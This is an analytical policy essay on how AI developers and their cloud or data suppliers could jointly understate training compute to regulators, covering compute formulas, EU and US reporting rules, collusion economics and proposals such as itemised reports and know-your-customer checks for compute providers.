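# Preventing AI developers and their suppliers from jointly hiding training compute and data use

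## What must be reported and what joint concealment means

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, while FLOP/s measures the speed of computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which legal duties begin. In October 2023 a US executive order used one to decide which developers had to report to the government, and the European Union, California and New York have since written similar thresholds into law. Compute thresholds suit regulators because developers can estimate their training compute before training starts, and because very few developers ever reach the thresholds.

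*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on figures developers report about themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. The natural way for a regulator to check these figures is to ask the companies that sold the developer its computing time or data. This check fails under joint concealment, in which a developer and a supplier act together to hide a reportable transaction, or its true size, from the regulator.

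### One transaction and the records it leaves

Suppose a developer rents 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days from a compute provider, a company that sells or lends access to AI chips, usually through the cloud. The provider bills in chip-hours (one chip reserved or used for one hour), so the invoice is for 4,000 × 24 × 60 = 5.76 million chip-hours. The developer also buys text for the same model from a data vendor, a company that sells, licenses, collects or makes data for training or testing.

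The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for turning the rental into training compute:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak speed the job achieves. The guidelines' H100 example uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%. With those values, the rental yields about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 40% utilisation it yields 8.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, although the invoice is the same.

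So the provider's paperwork gives three of the four factors and the developer's logs give the fourth, though the provider may know a good deal about that one too. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, and that this is probably enough to work out how much compute a job used. Ansari's longer list of what providers already collect includes chip types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider needs access to the customer's code and data to see which kind of data went into the run.

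The data vendor has a contract, an invoice and a list of what it delivered, and the developer has its own copies. These records also help in estimating compute, because the Commission offers a second formula for some large language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as the rental above. But D counts a token every time the model processes it, so a vendor could truthfully report a small delivery that was used in a very large run. One model in the Commission's worked examples went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

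This assumes that the buyer and seller are different companies. Some of the biggest developers run their own data centres, so no outside seller keeps separate records of the compute they use there. Heim and colleagues want the law to treat in-house supply like any other compute provision, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by not listing itself as a customer.

### Misreporting, joint concealment and confidentiality

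Suppose that utilisation in the same rental really was 50%, but the developer puts its training compute at 6 × 10^24 FLOP and therefore notifies nobody. If the provider's invoices still show 5.76 million chip-hours, the developer has misreported alone. An official who sees the invoices can work out that the developer's figure implies a utilisation of 29% and ask why it was so low.

A developer can report a wrong figure without hiding anything. The Commission accepts any estimation method as long as the developer believes the result to be accurate within 30% of the reported number. A developer that expected 40% utilisation and got 50% would have estimated 8.2 × 10^24 and used 1.03 × 10^25, which is inside that margin. It would then have to notify the Commission, since the guidelines also tell developers to keep monitoring their compute during training. The figure of 6 × 10^24 falls outside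 the margin.

Now suppose the provider's records also point to 6 × 10^24, because the provider has altered them or withheld the ones that would show a different figure. This is joint concealment, and the regulator can no longer detect the false report by comparing the developer's figure with the provider's records. A supplier takes part only if it knows what is being hidden and acts to help hide it. A cloud company that rents out chips without knowing what its customer told the EU is not taking part. Neither is a supplier that merely stays quiet when no rule requires it to speak. This exclusion matters quite a lot because few rules require suppliers to speak.

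Ordinary commercial confidentiality can look like joint concealment from outside. Cloud and data contracts routinely keep prices and volumes secret, and a developer has an honest reason to want this, since rivals would learn something about its next model from its chip-hours. The difference is whom the information is kept from. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a law that restricts more sensitive information to a narrower audience and gives the public only a summary of the training content. Article 78 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*) requires the Commission and everyone else applying the law to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they receive, including source code. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points to competition law as a working model, where courts let a closed group of people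 read sensitive documents that stay secret from everyone else.

A developer does nothing wrong by refusing to publish its chip-hours or by marking its notification confidential. Concealment means giving false information, or none, to a regulator with a legal right to it. A non-disclosure agreement can become part of the concealment if the parties use it to refuse a lawful request. Trade secrecy is a weak defence when the official asking already has a duty to keep the information secret.

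### The duties in force in December 2026

The EU has the most direct rule. Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate training compute before the main training run, because they allocate chips in advance. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and describe how the developer arrived at it. *Annex XI* (2024) of the Act requires the developer's technical documentation to include the compute used, the training time and how the developer obtained its data.

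The US federal government once had comparable reporting rules. Executive Order 14110 required reports from developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, and it also covered computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 Gbit/s. Heim and colleagues write that, under the order, the government had begun to require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Pistillo and colleagues identify the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. In June 2026, CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* reported that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share that information with the government.

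States have filled part of the gap on the developers' side. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to help decide which developers they cover. Covered developers must mainly report their safety practices and serious incidents. Illinois' SB 315 also targets developers of the most advanced models.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency for export controls, issued a rule that does reach suppliers. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting the chips remotely in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre when the sender knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to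 companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 H100s.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must report or file | To whom | Threshold |
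|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | Developer | Estimated training compute and the method of estimation | European Commission | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Developer | Compute used, training time, energy use, how it obtained its data | The Commission's AI Office, on request | General-purpose models (as a guide, above 10^23 FLOP) |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Safety framework; serious safety incidents | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | Above 10^26 FLOP |
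| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developer | Safety practices; serious safety incidents | New York State | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| US remote-access rule | Chip exporters and data-centre operators | Licence applications; records of checks on customers, kept on file | BIS | Above 12,000,000 total processing performance for the listed companies |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Nobody since January 2025 | Nothing | – | Formerly 10^26 operations |

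Only one of the table's rules now in force names a supplier, and it concerns who the customer is. Under this BIS rule, a chip exporter should obtain and keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is and who stands behind it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The exporter should treat a centre that cannot or will not provide enough information as a warning sign. An operator that later starts serving a listed company above the limit needs its own authorisation. The rule also requires some reporting. Anyone relying on the exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or content, has to tell BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). But none of this requires a supplier to report how many FLOP went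 into a given model, and the rule does not cover an American developer renting from an American cloud company.

The BIS limit applies to computing capacity, while the EU threshold applies to the total number of operations. At 50% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a customer could stay at the BIS limit and still pass the EU threshold by running the chips for long enough.

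Europe's rules have a gap at the next stage, when an official doubts a notification. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and further information from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model", the Act's term for the developer, but it does not mention cloud companies or data vendors. After requesting the developer's copy of a cloud invoice, the Commission cannot use Article 91 to ask the cloud company for the original.

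Malaysia may go further on the supply side. According to The Vanguard USA, its trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those figures would cover a whole site, so an official would still need to work out each customer's share.

### What kind of evidence exists

There appears to be no proven public case of a developer and a supplier jointly hiding training compute from an AI regulator. This is weak evidence about how often it happens, because regulators have hardly had time to catch anyone. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on these models until 2 August 2026, the American executive order lasted less than fifteen months, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. Most regulators also lack the supplier's records, which they would need to detect joint concealment.

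The evidence therefore comes from neighbouring fields, and export control is the closest because it covers the same chips and cloud companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that companies headquartered in China, which could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, seemed free to rent time on them elsewhere, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose among the top chip importers. BIS now maintains that its rules had prohibited such rentals since 2023. Yet the agency had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Many of the parties had reason to think the rentals legal, so it would be a stretch to call them all concealment. The episode does show that suppliers will build at scale to serve customers whom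 a rule was meant to exclude, and that a vague duty makes it hard to tell evasion from ordinary business.

The other fields are less closely related, but each is relevant in one respect. Securities law deals with companies that misstate their dealings to investors, sometimes with a trading partner's help. In copyright suits, courts can order developers to hand over records of their training data. Tax authorities have long compared what the payer and the recipient each report about the same payment. Competition law deals with the most similar motive, since a cartel is also an agreement between companies that all gain from secrecy. Authorities often uncover cartels by offering leniency, a reduced penalty or none, to the first member to report the cartel.

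## Why a developer and its supplier would hide a transaction together

A developer may want to understate its training compute because a lower figure can exempt it from a law. A supplier's reason to help is less obvious, because it gets paid for the chips or data either way and risks a fine of its own if it falsifies records. It will usually want something in return, so joint concealment depends on what the two companies stand to gain and lose together.

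### The condition for collusion

Let G be the developer's gain from concealment in dollars, which could include the cost of the duties it avoids and the extra sales from releasing a model sooner. Let c be the supplier's cost of helping, such as the cost of keeping a second set of records. The regulator detects the concealment with probability p, and then fines the developer F1 and the supplier F2.

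Suppose the developer pays the supplier an amount t for its help. The developer comes out ahead if t is less than G − pF1, and the supplier comes out ahead if t is more than c + pF2. A payment that suits both exists whenever G − pF1 is larger than c + pF2, or in other words when:

G − c − p(F1 + F2) > 0

The payment t drops out because one company receives whatever the other pays.

If G is $400 million, c is 0 and total fines are $1 billion, concealment pays as long as 400 − 1,000p is positive, so the regulator needs p to be above 40% to deter it. At p = 30%, the two companies have an expected gain of $100 million to share. A G of $400 million is plausible for a large developer. Anthropic had sales of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. At that rate, delaying a product that makes up a tenth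 of sales by a month would cost about $390 million in revenue. G would be much smaller under a rule that only required a notification and did not delay the release.

The condition assumes the developer keeps G even when the regulator catches it. If the regulator could take back G as well as impose the fines, p would only need to be about 29%. The condition also assumes both companies care only about average outcomes. That may be roughly right for a large company, but an executive who could lose their job or go to prison will probably be more cautious.

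### Side payments and the split of fines

The condition depends only on the total of the two fines. Suppose p is 30% and the fines are $800 million for the developer and $200 million for the supplier. The supplier then needs at least $60 million to take part, and the developer can afford to pay up to $160 million. If the two fines are swapped, the supplier needs at least $240 million and the developer can afford up to $340 million. They have $100 million to share in both cases, so shifting fines from one to the other changes only the size of the payment.

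How the fine is split between the two companies does matter if large payments are hard to make secretly. If the developer can secretly pay the supplier at most $100 million, the deal works when the supplier faces the $200 million fine but fails when it faces the $800 million one. The split also matters if either company can defect. Neither can enforce the deal in court, and a supplier facing the larger fine has more reason to report the deal first if the law offers leniency.

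*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies a similar problem inside organisations. A principal cannot watch an agent directly, so it hires a supervisor. In one example, a worker makes parts, and the supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the principal can see every payment, it can pay the supervisor the same wage whatever the report, so the supervisor has no reason to lie. But if the supervisor and worker can pay each other secretly, and the principal pays less when the supervisor reports more faults, the two do best if the supervisor reports few faults and they split the extra money. When the principal can see nothing except that the parts arrived, the supervisor's report is worthless.

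Here the regulator is the principal, the developer is the agent and the supplier is the supervisor. The regulator is arguably worse off than Tirole's principal, because the supplier's income comes from the developer. The developer could make a side payment by paying a slightly higher price per chip-hour. Tirole expected most hidden transfers to be non-monetary, and he argued that long-run relationships make coalitions between supervisor and agent easier to enforce.

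Still, the supervisor is worthless only in the extreme case. If the principal can observe something else correlated with quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that. For training compute, this could be a data centre's power use, and a regulator could penalise a provider whose reports were inconsistent with it. Tirole's evidence that supervisors collude is weak support here, since much of it comes from studies of French bureaucracies where foremen sided with their workers.

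A supplier can also help a developer hide a transaction by not monitoring it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. It finds that the principal can ignore this type of collusion if monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost. Billing records meet this condition because a supplier needs them to get paid. It needs detailed logs of each chip's activity less, so a developer could more easily persuade it to stop keeping them.

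Theory written specifically for AI rules has been slower to deal with collusion. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) looks for rules under which a company with a non-compliant model expects to lose money by entering the market, while a company with a compliant one expects to profit. It proves that such a rule exists only if every random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant and the boundary of the non-compliant set meets a technical condition. But the paper analyzes one company at a time and assumes that other companies' actions do not affect its outcome. The analysis includes no supplier who could help the developer falsify its evidence, so the result does not cover joint concealment.

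### How many people can keep the secret

Tax authorities face the same problem when they ask employers to report wages. An employer and a worker could agree to report the same low figure, but they rarely seem to. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) cites US tax authority estimates that people evade tax on 56% of income when third parties report little or none of it, and on less than 5% when third parties report a lot of it. Some of that gap may come from other differences, such as employers often withholding tax on wages before paying workers.

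Kleven and colleagues prove that if everyone in a firm could commit to staying silent, they would report no income at all. Their explanation for why this does not happen is that somebody eventually talks. An employee falls out with the boss, a new recruit objects, or someone gives an inspector the real accounts by mistake. If each of n insiders leaks independently with probability ε, the chance of at least one leak is:

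p = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.5%, p is about 63% with 200 insiders and 10% with 20. In the example above, where p had to exceed 40% to deter concealment, 102 insiders would be enough. With only 20, the regulator's own checks would have to catch about a third of cases to raise the combined probability to 40%.

These numbers are illustrative. If ε were 0.1%, p would be only 18% even with 200 insiders. Kleven and colleagues also assume that a leak always allows the government to verify the true records. If only half of leaks led to proof, p would be about 32% with 200 insiders and the original ε, which is too low to deter the concealment in the example.

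The independence assumption is probably wrong too. Colleagues share an employer, and often a confidentiality agreement and an interest in the company's share price. Suppose that at half of all companies nobody would ever talk, and at the other half each insider leaks with probability 1%. The average chance per insider is still 0.5%, but the chance of a leak among 200 people falls from 63% to 43%. For 20 people it barely changes. If only one company in ten employed anyone who would leak, the chance of a leak could never exceed 10%, however many people knew.

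Involving a second company helps the regulator. Suppose the 200 insiders are split evenly between a developer and a supplier, and each company independently has the same even chance of being one where people talk. The probability of a leak then rises from 43% to 53%. It also rises with time. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking per year, 20 people over five years are as likely to leak as 100 people in one year, at about 39%. The five-year figure is optimistic, though, because someone who has kept quiet for four years is probably less likely than average to talk in the fifth.

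Employees can expose a false report only if they know that it differs from what the company did. Hundreds of engineers may know that a training run used 4,000 chips for 60 days without knowing what the company told the regulator. Kleven and colleagues consider a version of their model in which each worker knows only about their own wages. In that version, the firm evades tax only on a few of its highest-paid employees, and the share of income it hides shrinks towards zero as the firm grows.

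That reassuring result doesn't carry over well to compute. Wages are spread across many workers, so a firm can hide only a small part of its payroll if few people know, whereas a single cloud contract can cover an entire training run. Illegal corporate tax shelters are a closer comparison. Kleven and colleagues say that a small number of key accountants understand these shelters, which save a great deal of tax. A regulator could raise n by requiring developers to show the reported figure to the engineers who worked on the run, who already know the true figure.

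Kleven and colleagues also report random audits of Danish firms, which found much less evasion at firms with more employees. They suspect the audits missed a good deal of evasion in the smallest firms, which would make the real difference larger. If the same pattern holds for suppliers, regulators should worry more about a small data vendor than about a large cloud company, because the vendor has fewer employees who could leak.

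### What each party would hide, and from whom

The case discussed so far is a developer hiding a large training run from a safety regulator. The developer and its supplier may also want to hide other things from other audiences, and sometimes they want to overstate the same figure they would understate to the regulator.

| Who gains | Audience | What they would hide or misstate | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
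| Developer | Safety regulator | Training compute, understated | Staying below a compute threshold |
| Developer and compute provider | Investors | Demand for compute, overstated | A higher valuation |
| Compute provider and its customer | Export-control agency | The identity of the buyer or its parent company | A sale that the agency might refuse to license |
| Developer and data vendor | Copyright holders and courts | Where the data came from | Avoiding damages or licence fees |
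| Developer and data vendor | A rival developer | Use of the rival's model outputs as training data | Cheaper data, possibly in breach of the rival's terms |

A developer that understates its compute to a regulator while advertising it to investors has to keep each from learning what it told the other. Officials therefore have a reason to compare the developer's notification with its securities filings.

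In the export-control case, the supplier gains directly from a sale it would otherwise lose. It may need no side payment, in which case c in the condition is negative. The buyer also has its own reasons to hide the sale, so the regulator cannot rely on either of them to disclose it.

A data vendor usually knows more about the data's source than the developer does, and a careless developer may never ask. The compute provider is unlikely to be involved. If the data came from a rival's model, the rival may have logs of the outputs it sold, which neither the developer nor the vendor can alter.

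### Financial ties and cloud credits

Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and compute provider have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when they are the same firm or close partners, because both benefit financially from rapid progress in AI. They want more outside scrutiny of these partnerships and suggest that governments might limit the ones that create the strongest incentives to collude, including through antitrust law.

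If the supplier owns a stake in the developer, a side payment may be unnecessary. The stake does not change the collusion condition, because G is the same whoever owns the developer. Suppose 20 people know the secret, so that p is about 10%, and the fines are $800 million for the developer and $200 million for the supplier. The developer's expected gain is $320 million. A supplier with no stake and no payment expects to lose $20 million by helping. If it owned 10% of the developer, its $32 million share of the gain would leave it $12 million ahead, and there would be no suspicious payment for an investigator to find.

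*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The report found that the three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, along with substantial non-monetary benefits, and that the cloud companies obtained shares of revenue and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The staff were studying competition and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

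Some of the money in these partnerships returns to the investor. *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* (Lee, 2026) describes how a significant part of Microsoft's $13 billion commitment to OpenAI reportedly took the form of credits for Microsoft's own cloud. OpenAI spent the credits on training, and Microsoft recorded the usage as revenue. Lee also notes that the FTC report documents commitments by developers to spend investment funds on their investors' cloud services. She worries that these deals make demand for compute look larger than it is, which would mislead investors and governments. Cash payments may also reveal little about how much compute a developer used, so a safety regulator needs records of chip-hours.

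Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 shows how much larger these ties have become. In it, Anthropic calls the big cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* puts its total commitments to six partners at more than $500 billion over a decade.

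The financing is also complicated. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching set levels of computing capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that notes from the chipmaker Broadcom pay Anthropic's chip rent, and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic disclosed these terms publicly, and they are not evidence of concealment. But a side payment would be easy to hide in contracts this large. The $60 million payment in the earlier example would be about 0.05% of a $110 billion commitment, small enough to pass for an ordinary price adjustment.

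Fixed spending commitments can also make a supplier more independent of the developer. Under the Amazon contract, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than it promised, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, NDTV Profit reports. Such terms make it hard for a developer to threaten to leave if the supplier refuses to falsify a report. Amazon's control over Anthropic is also limited, because its shares carry no votes and its stake cannot exceed 12%, but it still has an interest in Anthropic's success.

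### Why suppliers refuse

Most large suppliers probably have more to lose than the supplier in the simple example. Auditors check a publicly traded cloud company's revenue, and the company would have trouble explaining a large payment with no matching sale. Its managers also have little reason to leave a real sale out of the accounts, since investors reward revenue growth.

However, auditing revenue protects well against a missing sale but much less against a false description of a real one, because auditors mostly check the money and say little about what the chips were doing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. This covers running models for customers as well as training them. A provider could record every dollar correctly and still describe a training run as something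 else. Minimum commitments make the accounts even less informative, because a customer may pay for chips it never used.

Reputation gives a supplier another reason to refuse. In the example with p = 30%, where the two companies have $100 million to share, the expected loss exceeds the whole gain if being caught would also cost the supplier more than about $333 million in lost business. That is only 0.3% of a $110 billion contract, so a provider with many customers could quickly lose that much. A small supplier that depends on one developer has less other business to protect, and it may fear losing that developer more than a fine.

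Rivalry may be the supplier's strongest reason to refuse. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop their own AI models, and each could gain if a regulator caught a competitor. A developer that asks a rival to falsify records also gives that rival evidence it could use later. In its filing, Anthropic warns that the cloud companies can see its pricing and commercial terms and could favour their own models. In the collusion condition, whatever the supplier could gain by exposing the developer adds to c, because the side payment has to make up for it. However, the supplier's stake in the developer gives it a reason to collude. Which incentive is stronger will vary between partnerships, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a cloud company is independent just because it competes with its customer.

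### When the developer owns the chips

A developer that trains on its own chips doesn't need an outside compute provider to agree to concealment, so it makes no side payment. Concealment is profitable if G − c − pF is positive, where F is the developer's fine and c is its cost of falsifying records. Leniency for the first company to confess has no effect, because no other company could confess before it.

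If the law required the in-house cloud division to file its own report, the regulator would receive two reports from the same management. Comparing them could still reveal an honest mistake or a lie by one department, but it would help little if management itself had decided to lie. The possible leakers would also all work for one company, which in the earlier example lowered the chance of a leak among 200 people from 53% to 43%.

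Even a developer with its own data centre has to buy chips and electricity from outside suppliers. Kleven and colleagues point out that firms share information with other businesses as well as with their own employees, and that this makes collusion harder. The suppliers may not know how much compute went into training a model, but they know how many chips they delivered or how much power the site drew, and they have much less reason to lie about it.

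## Deciding what counts as training compute and who must report it

The same model can have several defensible figures for its training compute, and the largest may be more than twice the smallest. If the law doesn't specify which figure to report, a developer can choose the lowest and its supplier can back that choice without falsifying anything. The law also has to require suppliers to report, which the United States has tried to do several times since 2021 without much success.

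### Two calculations for one model

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the inputs to both of the Commission's formulas. The token formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D, counts the arithmetic the model needs. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which brings the total to 6. Meta's paper gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

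C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This works for a dense transformer, a common type of language model that uses all its parameters for every token. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P should be the number used per token.

The hardware formula starts from the chips. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours, and at the peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s those hours could have delivered:

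(3.084 × 10^7 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Dividing the first result by the second gives a utilisation of about 35%. If Meta spent some of those hours on anything besides the main run, utilisation during that run was higher.

Suppose a cloud company had supplied the chips and a regulator had only the company's invoice. If the regulator accepts any utilisation from 25% to 50%, the invoice is consistent with any total from 2.7 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That whole range lies between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26, so the uncertainty would matter little for Llama. But a run a quarter of the size could fall on either side of the EU's threshold.

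The Commission's 30% margin narrows the range only a little. A developer that achieved 35% of peak speed could report a total based on 27% and still be inside the margin, although it would have to believe the lower figure. Peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and an invoice for chip-hours doesn't show which the customer used.

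A regulator could assume 50% utilisation unless the developer produces logs that show less. For Llama, this would overstate the total by about 45%. That seems acceptable to me as a starting point, because the developer can use its logs to correct an overestimate, while the regulator has no way to correct an underestimate.

### What the total should include

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published guidelines on measuring training compute in May 2024. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that these guidelines let developers adapt the calculation to context, count only end-to-end training, and leave out recomputation and discarded branches of a project. They want developers to count all the compute they use to develop a model, with a few exemptions. Both sides have a stake in how compute is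 counted. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, while Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules and funds the other two researchers.

EU law is closer to the view of Casper and colleagues. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts computation for activities meant to improve a model before deployment as training compute, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

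**Recomputation.** Developers who are short of chip memory often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If a run repeats the entire forward pass for each token, the 6 in the token formula becomes 8, and a run of Llama's size rises from 3.8 to 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The repeated work doesn't make the model more capable, which is a fair reason to leave it out. But the supplier's chip-hours include it, so a regulator who excludes it needs to know how much there was.

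**Abandoned runs.** Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. Casper and colleagues argue that the rejected versions were still part of making the final model. They could be the largest item in the compute count. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that total compute use could be two to four times the compute used in the training itself. For a model like Llama, that would mean 7.6 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the upper part of that range is over California's threshold. It is harder to decide how to count an experiment that helped three different models, and Casper and colleagues accept that some cases like this will remain ambiguous.

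**Synthetic data.** Generating one token takes about 2 operations per model parameter, so a model with 405 billion parameters uses about 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens. If the developer trains on only the best 1 trillion, counting just those tokens would give a tenth of that figure. A developer that buys the text from another company may not know how much compute was used to generate it. Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate that compute, and they also want a separate threshold for cost, since the developer knows what it paid.

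In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure excluded the cost of R1, the teacher model. Even if the figure is accurate for direct costs, a regulator could learn little from it about what the model's capabilities had cost.

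During **reinforcement learning**, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results. Suppose the same 405-billion-parameter model writes 1 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from a quarter of them. The writing takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP and the learning 6.1 × 10^23, so a developer that applied the token formula only to the tokens used for learning would miss more than half of the total. The hardware formula is also less reliable here, because chips usually run at much lower utilisation when a model is writing than when it is learning.

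**Later fine-tuning.** The Commission's guidelines treat a developer's further work on its own model as part of that model's life, so the developer can't restart the compute count after release. Further work by another company is harder to account for. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a secondary threshold for further development of a model it already covered.

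Casper and colleagues would not count the compute used to make models and data that a developer gets free from others, because it is often impossible to find out. A developer could exploit this by publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource. They therefore suggest counting anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months. Their definition treats companies in a formal partnership as one developer, which stops partners from dividing up a model this way. It would not cover informal agreements, which companies that wanted to hide their cooperation would probably use instead of a contract.

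They also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. It would be safer to make developers report this compute and then subtract it, because an official can't question a large deduction if the developer never lists the work.

### How a vague rule permits an agreed understatement

Suppose a developer rents 10 million H100-hours and runs the chips at 40% utilisation, for a total of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider's invoice lists 6 million hours for the main training run, 2 million for generating data, 1.5 million for experiments and 0.5 million for safety testing. The main run alone comes to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

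If the law says only "training compute", the developer can report only the main run and stay below the EU's threshold. The provider can confirm that it supplied 6 million hours for training. The two reports agree, and every number in them is true. Even if the companies chose the invoice categories together with the aim of staying below the threshold, an official would struggle to prove that either had given false information.

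In the collusion condition, the fines F1 and F2 are zero because there is no offence to punish. The cost of helping, c, is also close to zero because the provider doesn't need a second set of records. The understatement is therefore worthwhile whenever the developer gains anything from it.

Under the clearer rule in recital 111, the compute used to generate data counts, so the total is at least 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer must notify. If it still reports 8.5 × 10^24, it has broken a rule. A provider that knowingly helped it can also be liable if the law gives providers their own duty.

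Casper and colleagues propose that developers file an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. The most useful version for preventing concealment would start with all the chip-hours the developer used and show how it got from there to the reported total. The supplier would report only the chip-hours, so it would not have to decide what counts as training.

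### Know-your-customer checks for compute

Egan and Heim propose requiring compute providers to run know-your-customer checks, like those used in banking, on any customer whose use could exceed a compute threshold. The provider would verify the company, its directors and its owners, ask what the compute was for, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

The provider already counts chip-hours for billing, so it can convert them into FLOP. With H100s at 50% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which here would be 2.8 and 4.5 million chip-hours. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off its access.

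They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. They also thought providers would notice large orders anyway, since these usually go through a sales team. This was reasonable in 2023, but the biggest developers now rent so much compute that a regulator would learn very little from a warning about total use. A customer with 100,000 H100s would pass 5.6 million chip-hours in a little over two days, perhaps just by running existing models for the public. The provider would need to report chip-hours by cluster and period for anyone to connect them with a particular model.

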